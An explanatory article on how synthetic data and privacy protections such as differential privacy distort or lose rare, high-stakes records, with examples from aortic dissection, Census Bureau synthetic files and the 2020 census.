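# How synthetic training data loses rare, high-stakes cases

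## Synthetic data and the problem of rare cases

Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model, called the generator, produces after training on real ones. A hospital, bank or census office trains a generator on its files and uses the new records in place of the originals or alongside them. A synthetic patient has an age, a blood pressure and a diagnosis, but does not correspond to a real person. The records often serve to train another model, called the downstream model, for a task such as suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms.

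*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) adopts a broader definition of synthetic data from a report for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The definition covers anything that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates for a data science task, including simulations, which need little or no collected data if the rules behind them are reliable, as the laws of gravity are. A simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not think of, whereas a generator can leave out things that were in the records, especially uncommon ones.

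### Why organisations make synthetic data

One reason is confidentiality. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out two requirements for a shared synthetic file. It is valid if every analysis an outside researcher needs gives about the same result on the synthetic records as on the real ones, and private if nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's record was in the real data. A file may give the right average age of the patients but get the count of a rare disease badly wrong. Usually neither the data holder nor the researcher knows which properties of the real data have carried over, and this leaves findings in what Kulynych and colleagues call an "epistemic limbo".

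Other users have too few records, so they add synthetic ones to a real training set, which is called augmentation. McDuff, Curran and Kadambi (2023), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, argue that this could make a model better at detecting conditions that are rare in its training data, provided it does not just learn to recognise the synthetic examples as synthetic. But Kulynych and colleagues point out that a generator fitted to the same small dataset cannot add information about patients the dataset does not cover. It may still help a little by smoothing the downstream model's boundary between diagnoses. Larger gains need an outside source, such as another hospital's records. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, imagine someone generating 1,000 synthetic patients from ten Native American individuals. The result would look like a large sample,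 although all its information about that population would come from those ten people.

Developers of large language models and image generators produce synthetic text or images in bulk because their demand for training data has outrun the supply. Kulynych and colleagues describe one success, in which researchers used a captioning model to write detailed descriptions of web images whose original captions were brief and often irrelevant. Image generators trained on the new captions followed users' prompts more closely. The captioning model had learned from careful descriptions elsewhere, so here too the synthetic data carried outside information. When models train on the output of earlier models without fresh real data, variety can shrink from one round to the next, a process researchers call model collapse.

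### Rare, high-stakes, and both

Rarity and stakes are separate properties. Many unusual records in a hospital's files could be lost without harm, and heart attacks are dangerous but not rare. The problem is with records that are both rare and harmful to get wrong. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) defines extreme events this way, and its examples include market crashes and natural disasters. The emergency medicine term for such cases is "high acuity low occurrence", which appears in a blog post by Wells (2020), *Aortic dissection a needle in a haystack*.

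Medicine has many such cases, partly because it divides illness so finely. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the hospital records of 45,517 patients, which contained 6,955 different diagnosis codes. A small minority of the codes accounted for most of the entries, while thousands of others were each rare. The body also produces a limited range of symptoms, so a dangerous condition often looks like a common one that needs quite different treatment.

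One example is aortic dissection, in which the inner lining of the body's main artery tears and blood forces its way into the artery wall. Briggs and Cline (2024), in *Diagnosing aortic dissection*, describe it as typically fatal if missed, and add that no single symptom or examination finding is enough to raise suspicion. *Misdiagnosis of aortic dissection*, a 2022 systematic review, pooled 12 studies with 1,663 patients and found a misdiagnosis rate of 33.8%. Doctors most often mistake it for acute coronary syndrome, the group of blocked-artery emergencies that includes heart attacks, according to Ban, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection and non-ST-segment elevation*. Patients with that syndrome get two drugs that stop blood from clotting, and those drugs can be fatal to a patient with a dissection.

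It is not certain how much harm blood thinners do in aortic dissection. Hori, Morikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients*, followed 685 patients and found no significant difference in hospital deaths between those who were already taking blood thinners when the dissection began and those who were not. But these patients had survived long enough to reach a university hospital, and a long-standing prescription differs from a dose given in error. The firmer claim, reported in *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection*, is that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding and make it harder to decide on emergency surgery.

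A hypothetical hospital network wants to share 100,000 records of emergency visits for chest pain, 40 of which are aortic dissections. These figures are invented, and the real rate is probably higher. Alter, Eskin and Allegra, in *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare*, reviewed 9.5 million visits to 33 emergency departments in New York and New Jersey and found one dissection for every 980 patients with chest pain not due to injury, which would be about 100 in a file of this size. Even at that rate, an emergency physician would diagnose one only every three or four years.

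### From the real record to the downstream model

The 40 records pass through six steps, and each of them offers a way to lose a dissection.

1. The network assembles the real records. If it shortens its diagnosis codes, dissections can merge with a milder condition before any model sees them.
2. It applies privacy protection, by withholding or blurring details or by adding random noise, as in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Noise that hardly disturbs a count of 50,000 can swamp a count of 40.
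3. It fits the generator. Forty records in 100,000 carry so little weight that a generator can ignore them and still match the data well overall.
4. It samples new records from the generator. Chance alone may leave dissections out of a small sample, and so may settings that favour typical output.
5. It filters the result, and a true but unusual combination of values can look like an error.
6. Someone trains the downstream model, which may treat the few remaining dissections as noise.

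The order can vary. For example, some methods add the privacy noise while fitting the generator, which combines the second and third steps.

Losses at the first step are easy to overlook because they happen before anyone makes synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues criticise the habit of cutting the 6,955 diagnosis codes down to 1,071 broader categories, which puts ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes, in the same category as a harmless fast heartbeat. Selecting records by symptom can also exclude cases. According to Alter and colleagues, about a fifth of dissections come without chest pain, so a dataset of chest-pain visits would leave those patients out.

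At the fitting step, the training objective causes the loss of rare cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on the privacy of synthetic data, explains that generators learn to make the data as a whole probable, which rewards accuracy where records are dense and gives little support where they are sparse. Sampling can reduce variety further. Some generators let the user request records of a stated type and choose how strictly the output should match it. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, note that a stricter setting can reduce the variety within the group. Even a perfect generator can miss rare cases when the sample is small. If the network draws only 1,000 records, the expected number of dissections is 0.4, and about two times in three there will be none.

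Koul and colleagues recommend filtering out outliers such as implausible laboratory values, but in the same article they warn against losing clinically significant cases. Both recommendations are sound, but somebody has to decide whether an odd value is a mistake or a real, rare event. For example, D-dimer is a substance in the blood that rises when clots break down. In the study by Ban and colleagues, its median was 140 nanograms per millilitre in patients with acute coronary syndrome and 3,093 in patients with dissection. A filter with limits based on the first group would remove much of the second.

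Small losses at each step also compound. If each of the five steps before training kept 80% of the dissections, a synthetic file of the original size would contain about 13 instead of 40.

### Four things that can happen to a rare case

Most simply, a rare case can disappear from the synthetic data. In PsyPost's *Intersectional hallucinations the AI flaw that could lead to dangerous misinformation*, Ericka Johnson describes an experiment with the machine learning scientist Saghi Hajisharif on data about adults from the 1990 US census. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes. The real data had 40 countries of origin, while a synthetic version had 31. Once they knew about the gap, they could adjust the method to restore the missing countries, but only with careful curation.

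Jiang and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They tested five generators of patient records. The best reproduced 55% of the real diagnosis codes at least once, and the worst 21%. Part of this shortfall comes from sample size, because they compared about 10,000 synthetic patients with 45,517 real ones. A code that only one real patient had would be missing from a random sample of 10,000 of the real patients about four times in five. But sample size cannot explain why one generator produced 3,849 different codes and another 1,467 from roughly the same number of patients.

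Synthetic data can also include a rare case but make it rarer. If the synthetic file contained 10 dissections instead of 40, it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how common the condition is, and would give the downstream model a quarter of the examples. The same experiment gives some support for this. With every generator, real and synthetic frequencies agreed well for the most common tenth of codes and hardly at all for the rarest. However, poor agreement does not show whether a given code became rarer or more common, and some of it is again sampling noise.

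Drift is harder to see, because the number of rare cases can stay correct while their features move toward those of the common case. Bi and colleagues list the blending of distinct subpopulations as a typical failure of variational autoencoders, generators that compress each record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. In the data of Ban and colleagues, patients with dissection had a median age of 53 and 3% had diabetes, compared with 64 and 28% for patients with acute coronary syndrome. A generator that blurred the two groups might produce 40 correctly labeled dissections, but in patients of about 60 with a D-dimer of a few hundred and diabetes in one case out of five. A model trained on these records would learn a version of dissection that hardly differs from acute coronary syndrome, the condition it is supposed to distinguish from dissection.

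The last possibility is a combination of values that never occurs in reality. Johnson and Hajisharif also found these in their census data, and with Francis Lee they discuss them as "intersectional hallucinations" in *The ontological politics of synthetic data* (2025). In the chest-pain file, a record might combine two ordinary values that can't both be true, such as a dissection confirmed by a scan in a patient who never had a scan.

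These outcomes can occur together, and a generator that avoids one may still produce another. Bi and colleagues note that "subgroup" can mean a cluster that a model finds in the data, a rare region of the distribution, or a group that experts define by criteria from outside the data. A generator may preserve every cluster and still misrepresent the experts' group. Patients with dissection are an expert-defined group, because doctors define the condition by a tear in an artery. These patients may not form a distinct cluster in a table of ages, blood pressures and test results.

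### Why nobody notices

When a statistical office withholds a figure from a published table, it normally marks the cell, so the reader knows that something is missing. A synthetic file has no such marks. It has the same columns as the original and as many rows as its maker chooses to generate, and each row describes a believable patient. A cardiologist reading it might notice an impossible record, but if the dissections were missing, no single row would reveal their absence.

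The loss barely shows in summary figures either. If dissection patients are on average 11 years younger than the others, deleting all 40 raises the average age in the file by less than two days. The sure way to discover the loss is to compare the number of dissections in the file with the number in the real records, but recipients cannot do that when the file was made to keep those records confidential. Most researchers would have no reason to check, because the file contains 100,000 plausible patients, and a researcher who did notice that the chest-pain file had no dissections could not tell whether the hospitals saw none or the generator dropped them. Koul and colleagues call the unwarranted confidence that people place in models trained on synthetic data "synthetic trust".

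## What census agencies learned from publishing synthetic records

Users of official statistics, like the recipients of a synthetic hospital file, usually can't check the data against real records. But the US Census Bureau has made synthetic records since 2003, and for one product it agreed to rerun outside researchers' analyses on the confidential data. Two Bureau employees later compared the synthetic and confidential versions across a wide range of analyses. Their comparison provides direct evidence of which people a synthetic file represents well and which it gets wrong.

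### Two proposals from 1993

Researchers want microdata (files with one record per person, household or business), but agencies collect the answers under a promise of confidentiality. By the early 1990s, statisticians were already using models to fill in answers that people had skipped, for example by predicting a missing income from someone's age and job. In 1993 Donald Rubin and Roderick Little, writing in the same issue of the *Journal of Official Statistics*, suggested also using models to replace answers that people had given, and publishing the modelled values instead.

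*Data Synthesis and Perturbation for the American Community Survey* (Freiman, Lauger and Reiter, 2017) credits Rubin with the idea of fully synthetic data, in which a model generates every record. It credits Little with partially synthetic data, in which the model generates only some records or variables and the rest stay as collected.

The choice between partial and full synthesis matters for rare cases. Suppose the hospital network in the chest-pain example replaced only its patients' ages and home districts. The file would still contain 40 aortic dissections with their real test results, but someone who knew enough of the remaining details might recognise a patient. Full synthesis breaks the link between record and person, but the number of dissections then depends on the model.

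### Building a record one variable at a time

For household data, the Bureau has relied on sequential synthesis, which predicts each variable from those already synthesised. The method uses a basic rule of probability: the chance of a combination of values is the chance of the first value, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For three variables, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

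p(sex, age, wages) = p(sex) × p(age | sex) × p(wages | sex, age)

Freiman and colleagues applied this to about 2,500 adults in one part of Washington, DC.

1. They put the variables in order: sex, age, race, Hispanic origin, education, marital status and wages. The later variables are the ones that analysts usually try to explain with the earlier ones.
2. They drew a sex for each synthetic person, at roughly the frequencies in the real data.
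3. To predict age, they fitted a decision tree to the real records. A tree splits the records into two groups, then splits each group again, always choosing the split that makes the members of each group most alike. It stops before any group has fewer than five records. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
4. They sent each synthetic person down the tree to a leaf and, in the simplest version, gave that person the age of a randomly chosen real person in the leaf.
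5. They did the same for every later variable, with all the earlier variables as predictors. The trees learned only from real records, but each new person travelled down them with synthetic values.

The formula is exact, but the fitted trees only approximate it. A relationship between two variables survives only if the tree for the later variable captures it. Each leaf must hold at least five records, so a group of three people can never have one to itself, and its synthetic values come partly from other people. In the study by Ban and colleagues, 3% of patients with dissection had diabetes, which would be about one of the 40 in the chest-pain file. A synthetic patient with both conditions would get test results from a leaf that includes at least four real patients who did not have both.

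### Why agencies fear outliers most

Freiman and colleagues give the example of a famous athlete who earns $31 million a year in a county where nobody else earns close to that. Anyone who finds that wage in the data can guess whose it is. Adding a little noise to the wage does not help, because $29 million would point to the same person, and enough noise to hide the athlete would spoil the data for most other purposes. Agencies often use top-coding, which lowers every value above a limit to the limit. This protects the athlete, but researchers lose information about very high earners.

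Synthetic data can reveal the highest real income even though no synthetic record belongs to the athlete. Freiman and colleagues made 50 synthetic copies of their Washington data and tried to work out the highest real income, just over $1 million, from the copies alone. When the synthetic wages were drawn from actual values, the highest wage across all the copies was a very good estimate.

A researcher with one synthetic copy could easily miss a rare case that an intruder with 50 copies would find. Suppose the top earner is in a leaf with four other people, and five synthetic people reach that leaf. The chance that none of them draws the top wage, so that the copy loses the top earner completely, is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The chance that all 50 copies lose the top earner is negligible.

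Freiman and colleagues then added noise by drawing wages from a smooth curve around the real values in each leaf. In one version, they also allowed wages above the leaf's real maximum. With the heaviest noise, this version raised the average wage from $69,311 to $83,280. The average rose because the program redrew any wage outside the permitted range, and more draws fell below the range than above it, since wages in most leaves bunch near the bottom. Even with noise, the highest income was easier to estimate than the researchers thought acceptable.

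### How some groups scatter into small cells

People can also stand out through a combination of ordinary values. This is more likely in subgroups whose attributes are more independent of each other, because their members are spread across table cells that each hold fewer people. The US standards institute NIST, which publishes tools for scoring synthetic data, built a set of test data called Diverse Communities around this finding.

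Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people are each described by occupation, education and income band, with ten equally common values for each attribute and so 1,000 possible combinations. In the first group, occupation determines education and income band, so everyone falls into one of ten combinations, with 100 people in each. In the second group, the attributes are unrelated, so each combination has one person on average, and about 370 people have a combination that nobody else in the group shares.

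The two groups are the same size, and any single attribute looks identical in both. But a rule that withheld every cell with fewer than ten people would remove the entire second group and none of the first. A generator would also have more difficulty with the second group, where it has about one example of each combination, compared with 100 in the first. Real groups fall between these extremes, but the example shows that a subgroup's size poorly predicts how well it will survive.

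Aortic dissection probably resembles the second group more than most illnesses do, because its symptoms vary so much. Forty patients with it would show more combinations of symptoms than 40 patients with an illness that looks much the same in everyone.

### The SIPP Synthetic Beta against its source

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) is a Census Bureau survey of American households. The Bureau linked respondents to their tax and Social Security records, but the linked file was too revealing to publish, so it released a fully synthetic version called the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The Bureau used sequential synthesis with regression models instead of trees, and repeated the process to make four synthetic files. Researchers average their results across the four files and use how much those results differ to judge how much uncertainty the synthesis added.

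Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, ran the same analyses on the synthetic files and the confidential source, which covers roughly 783,000 people. They computed more than 500 statistics involving earnings, on subjects such as wage gaps, schooling, retirement and disability. The table gives some of their results.

| Analysis | Confidential file | Synthetic files |
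|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of having any earnings after disability begins, for people who receive disability benefits | −28.2 percentage points | −2.1 percentage points |
| How much one person's earnings vary over the years (standard deviation), average person | $12,540 | $25,930 |
| The same, median person | $7,820 | $11,110 |
| Effect of a 10% higher minimum wage on teenagers' wages | about +4% | no detectable effect |
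| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, compared with not finishing high school | 328% | 453% |
| Effect of being eligible for the Vietnam War draft on later earnings | −11.43% | −11.65% |

People who receive disability benefits are the closest thing in the study to a rare, high-stakes case. The synthetic files still included them, and the synthetic sample of people who had applied for benefits was about 50% larger than the real one, with 1.37 million yearly observations instead of 917,000. But their work histories had drifted. In the confidential data, employment dropped steeply once the disability began, while in the synthetic data it declined gradually over the years. A policymaker who used the synthetic files would conclude that people who go on disability benefits mostly keep working.

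Stanley and Totty offer a partial explanation. If someone earned nothing and the model gives them $5, the error is tiny in dollars, but it turns a person without work into a worker. A generator can therefore score well on earnings amounts while misclassifying who worked.

The synthetic data overstated the size of another small group. In one analysis, people aged 62 to 70 with wages near the legal minimum accounted for 27,000 yearly observations in the confidential file and 51,000 in the synthetic files. The synthetic data contained too many low earners in general, and that excess was undiluted in a narrowly defined low-wage group.

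Synthesis added extremes to the tail of the earnings data. On average, a person's earnings varied about twice as much in the synthetic files as in reality, but at the 90th percentile of variation, which only a tenth of people exceed, the figure was only 36% higher. Most of the increase in the average must therefore come from a small number of synthetic people with very unstable earnings. The Bureau had modelled the level of earnings in each period, not the change from one year to the next, and Stanley and Totty think this is why analyses that follow the same person over time did badly. For example, ten estimates from the confidential data found that an extra year of schooling raised earnings by 2% to 8%. Only one of the ten synthetic estimates was still positive and statistically significant.

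The result for teenagers has a different cause from the subgroup losses it resembles. Stanley and Totty added each state's minimum wage after the synthesis, so the generator was not trained on it and could not have preserved its relationship with other variables. Other analyses that added outside data this way also failed, whatever the size of the group.

The synthetic files closely matched the real data for broad groups. Median earnings were nearly identical for men, women, Black and White Americans, and people at each level of education. Averages, which are more sensitive to extreme values, differed most for highly educated people. The files also reproduced the rise and later flattening of the earnings advantage of a college degree, and their share of missing earnings was within half a percentage point of the true figure.

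The draft result is the best evidence that synthetic data can preserve a narrow group. Eligibility depended on a person's exact date of birth and applied to fewer than ten birth years, but the synthetic estimate was almost perfect. However, the synthetic data lost the small real difference in schooling between people born in different quarters of the year, because the model for education treated date of birth as a smooth scale and could not represent calendar quarters.

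The typical error was 8% for descriptive figures such as averages and counts, and 24% for regression results. Excluding one of the disability analyses lowers the regression error to 12%. Of 94 regression estimates, 63% led to the same statistical conclusion in the synthetic and original data. When the conclusions differed, the synthetic data usually hid a real relationship. In 33% of the estimates, a real relationship was no longer statistically significant, and in some of these its direction had also changed. Only 2% showed a relationship that did not exist, and another 2% showed a significant relationship in the wrong direction.

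Stanley and Totty regard their results as a lower bound on what synthetic data can achieve, because the regression method dates from 2003, tree-based methods can be more accurate, and the confidential file itself contains errors. This is fair for average accuracy, but a newer generator could improve the average a good deal and still get disability recipients wrong, since they have little effect on the average.

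### Checking a result on the confidential data

The Census Bureau designed the synthetic files to be used with a validation service, often called a validation server, which reruns researchers' code on the confidential data. According to the Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, researchers apply for access, download the four synthetic files and develop their analysis on their own computers. Once the code runs without errors, they send it to the Bureau, where staff run it, check that the output reveals nothing about individuals and email the approved results. The Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish anything from the synthetic files without first validating it this way.

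For a famous study, the economists Marianne Bertrand, Emir Kamenica and Jessica Pan examined how often wives earn more than their husbands. In the confidential data, the number of couples drops abruptly where the wife's share of their joint income passes one half. The synthetic files also had fewer couples above that point than below it, but the sudden drop was missing because a regression model produces smooth relationships unless someone builds in a jump. Bertrand and her colleagues found the drop only when the Bureau ran their code on the real records.

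Validation is less useful for rare cases than this success suggests. Small samples are the most likely to reveal something about an individual, and the Bureau lists them among the reasons a request can take much longer than the usual minimum of seven working days. The Bureau also limits how much output each project can validate, because every released result reveals a little more about the people in the file.

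The service also answers only the questions that researchers send in. Bertrand and her colleagues went ahead even though the synthetic data did not show what they were looking for. Others might see no effect in a small group and drop the idea. This could happen often if a third of real relationships fade in the synthetic data. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, list among the open questions how synthetic data influences the development of research ideas.

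They also doubt that the service could grow in its original form. Staff read and ran the code by hand, and it often broke because of missing files or different software versions. Automation could help with much of this. Verification, in which the agency reports only how similar the synthetic and real results are, would take fewer resources, but it still requires staff time and weakens privacy somewhat.

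### Experiments with larger surveys

The American Community Survey is the Bureau's main source of yearly information about small places and population groups. Its public microdata are a sample of the responses with some details coarsened, top-coded or altered, and the Bureau expects to need more such protection as identifying people becomes easier. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Totty and Dajani describe a prototype that could offer an alternative, again with a validation service.

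Households made the task harder than in the Washington experiment, because the ages of spouses, parents and children are related. Freiman, Totty and Dajani could not model everyone's details jointly because the data were too sparse. Instead, the prototype first synthesises a few variables for the whole household together, such as its members' ages, and then completes each person's record separately. For larger households, the program adds matching synthetic people until the household is the right size. This process can lose unusual family relationships that are not among the selected variables.

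They tested the prototype with a bank of about 1,700 regression statistics. For statistics the existing public file could also produce, the synthetic data led to the same conclusion as the confidential data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public file. The 90% figure is much better than the 63% for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, although the two tests used different analyses. It is an average over many questions, with no separate figure for small groups.

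The privacy test is more informative about rare households. Freiman, Totty and Dajani simulated an intruder who could identify some households in the confidential data, and then looked for similar records in the synthetic data. They ran the test in Alabama, North Dakota and Pennsylvania, with and without those households in the generator's training data. Most of the identified households had a lookalike somewhere in their state, but most had none in their own local area. Leaving them out of the training data changed these shares by at most 2.5 percentage points. That is good for privacy, since a lookalike is not evidence that the real household took part. But a researcher studying one local area would usually not find its most recognisable households in the synthetic data.

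Businesses are even harder to synthesize, because a few large firms can dominate an industry. Thompson, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Final Report*, investigated synthetic records for the Bureau's Economic Census. Their generator modeled each industry as a mixture of overlapping bell curves, which can fit irregular and lopsided data. It kept only synthetic businesses that passed the Bureau's checks for plausible values.

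Unusual businesses dropped out of the data before the generator ran. The team covered only businesses that had operated for the full year, although those that open or close during a year can make up a substantial part of an industry's totals. The team also dropped 12 of the 54 industries that experts had recommended, mostly because individual sites had not reported their sales. The remaining data varied less than the real economy because the Bureau had often filled in missing or doubtful answers with simple predictions, which vary less than real answers, and even a generator that copied the file perfectly would reproduce this reduced variation.

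### The 2026 order against noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, restricted how the Bureau may protect its data. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening, which means publishing less detail, the preferred method for all their statistical products. It allows suppression, which means withholding values, only as a last resort, and bans noise infusion, which it defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries.

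The order does not mention synthetic data, but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, classifies it as noise infusion, along with swapping, in which an agency exchanges details between records. Hart (2026) describes the Bureau's rules more precisely in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. The Bureau may not use synthesis as the final protection for a published product, such as by replacing sensitive details in the American Community Survey. It may still use synthesis to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and let researchers develop code for a validation server. That last use seems to allow something like the SIPP Synthetic Beta, as long as the published results come from the confidential data.

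The department's stated reason is accuracy. The Bureau added random noise to the 2020 census and acknowledges concerns that this made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Its acting director, George Cook, said at a meeting of statisticians in Boston on 2 August that the Bureau should "disseminate more or less what it's collected". *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials at the meeting also said noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users.

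Critics object to the order's content and to how the department introduced it. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticizes the order for taking effect immediately, without public comment, and for overriding the agencies' technical experts. At the Boston meeting, at least three audience members accepted that putting accuracy first is a policy choice, but said that choosing the method is a technical decision for the agency's experts. Jarosz and colleagues, who report these comments, also cite leaked plans for the 2030 census, which they interpret as using the order as a pretext to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Dropping those questions would remove whole subgroups from the data before the Bureau applied any privacy method.

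The main practical objection concerns small groups. APDU, an association of data users, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). The Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and population groups. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials have warned about the data used to draw voting districts. The last such file without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no separate count of people of voting age, and figures for individual blocks only in some areas.

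An earlier project supports the critics. The Bureau once tried to build an online system that would produce tables on request but withhold any with very small cells. Freiman, Lauger and Reiter report that it often refused tables for neighbourhoods and, less often, for counties, and that simulated attacks still succeeded. The Bureau abandoned the idea. Stanley and Totty's results support the department's concern about accuracy, at least when people use synthetic data without validation. But the order also rules out publishing a synthetic file as the finished product even when validation is available, a combination the Bureau's own researchers had been developing. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* suggests this combination as a possible alternative for users who lose access to detailed data, if the order permits it.

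The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 people, now decides the details. It issued its first rules in July, according to North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026). On 4 August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey. It plans to publish trial data for the next census in mid-2027 and to complete the survey's transition to the new methods by 2029.

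### A blank cell and a plausible number

Hart reports one argument for the order, that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression more easily than those of noise, and so can allow for them. Suppose a county has only three widows under 30. If the Bureau suppresses the figure, the table shows a symbol in that cell. If it coarsens the ages, the table shows a total for widows under 50, with no separate figure for younger ones. A synthetic file might contain none, two or six young widows, and any of these would look like an ordinary count.

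When an agency deletes a whole record from a microdata file, no symbol marks the deletion. Even a clearly marked blank doesn't help someone plan services for the people whose data it hides. A synthetic file can also carry a warning, as the SIPP Synthetic Beta did, but users can't rely on a general warning to distinguish median earnings, which were almost exactly right, from disability, which was badly wrong.

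The American Community Survey prototype allows a rough comparison of visible and hidden losses. Researchers could not calculate almost 300 of the roughly 1,700 test statistics from the existing public file, because the Bureau had coarsened or top-coded the necessary details. Anyone who needed one of these statistics would notice immediately. Among the remaining 1,400, the synthetic data led to a different conclusion from the confidential data in about 140 cases, and the public file did so in about 80, but users of either file cannot tell from it which statistics are affected.

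## Why privacy protection falls hardest on rare records

Differential privacy adds enough noise to a table to hide any one person. This takes the same amount of noise in a group of 40 as in a group of 20,000, so the figures for the small group lose far more of their accuracy. The errors are hard to see in any single figure, but an agency can calculate their typical size in advance.

### What differential privacy guarantees

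Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that turns confidential records into something published, such as a table or a synthetic file. The procedure has to involve chance, so that the same records could lead to many different outputs. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular patient and the other leaves her out. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, give the standard condition, which must hold for every set S of possible outputs:

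P(output in S, patient included) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, patient left out)

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and epsilon (ε) is a positive number that the data holder chooses.

Suppose an output has a 10% chance of appearing when the patient's record is left out of the data. With an epsilon of 0.1, its chance with her record included must be between 9% and 11%, so anyone who sees the output learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data. With an epsilon of 1, the range widens to 3.7% to 27%. With an epsilon of 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the upper limit is above 100% and no longer restricts the chance.

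Later computation on the output can't weaken the guarantee, so a generator trained under it can produce any number of synthetic records. But each new use of the real records adds to the total epsilon. Two tables with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of 0.2 if the same patients appear in both. Data holders therefore set a limit on the total, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the things they want to publish.

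### The same noise on 40 and on 20,000

The simplest way to protect a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most one, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

Suppose the chest-pain file also has 20,000 patients with acute coronary syndrome, alongside its 40 with aortic dissection. An error of 14 is 0.07% of the coronary count but 35% of the dissection count. About one time in seven, the published number of dissections would be wrong by more than 20, half the true figure.

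Breaking a count into smaller groups makes the distortion worse. If the 40 patients came from 20 hospitals, two from each, every hospital's count would get its own noise with a standard deviation of 14, and about 41% of those counts would fall below zero.

A synthetic file can't contain a negative number of patients, so the program has to change the negative counts. Setting them to zero removes the errors that were too low and keeps the ones that were too high. The average published count for a hospital with two dissections would then be about six, and the 20 hospitals together would appear to have about 122 dissections instead of 40. A hospital with no dissections would show five on average. In *Formal Privacy and Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Freiman, Rodríguez and colleagues expected this problem in a survey where nearly all of the huge number of possible answer combinations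 are empty. They expected that requiring counts of zero or more would create false rare cases much more often than it erased real ones.

Some programs instead drop any cell whose noisy count is below a threshold. With a threshold of 20, each hospital would have an 8% chance of keeping its dissections in the data. On average, one or two hospitals would keep them, each showing about 30 cases, and about one time in six no hospital would. A researcher could easily mistake the remaining cases for a local outbreak or a specialist centre. The total across all hospitals would average about 50, so checking it might not reveal the problem.

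### Noise in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, in a system called TopDown. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan et al., 2023) describes its two stages. First, the system counted people by voting age, Hispanic origin, race and type of housing, and added random noise with an average of zero to the counts for every area from the nation down to the census block. These attributes allow 2,016 combinations and the median populated block has 23 people, so almost every combination had a count of zero in a typical block before the noise was added. Second, the system adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative, smaller areas added up to larger ones, and each state's total population was exact. This produced a file of artificial person records, from which the Bureau could make its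 tables.

Kenny and colleagues needed the true counts to measure the errors, so they used a test in which the Bureau had run its 2010 records through the 2020 system, TopDown. The published 2010 figures had instead been protected by swapping, which exchanged households between blocks but left each block's total population unchanged. The published block totals therefore matched the confidential ones, and the researchers could compare them directly with the TopDown results.

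The average error in a block's population was 4.9 people after the second stage, down from 39.1, which is more people than live in a typical block. The Bureau estimated that missed and double-counted people caused an error of 5.5 per block and other mistakes 1.5, so the privacy error was about as large as the errors the census already had.

That comparison is less reassuring for small places. Counting errors average 14.5 people in blocks with more than 1,000 residents, but only 0.4 in blocks with fewer than ten. The privacy error stays about the same at every size, so in the smallest blocks it is much larger than the counting error. TopDown also tended to overcount small blocks by two or three people and undercount large ones, as one would expect when a program can't publish negative numbers.

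For racial groups, the typical error was about three people per block, which can exceed the number of people in a small group. Errors were also larger for areas that the system did not treat as separate units when it added noise, such as voting districts, and Kenny and colleagues expect the same for individual Native American reservations. Errors were minor for counties and other large populations.

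Swapping, the older method, was not clearly better for small groups. It produced errors of similar size in the racial counts, and it was more likely to swap households that stood out because they had unusual attributes or lived in a small block. Its advantage was keeping total populations exact.

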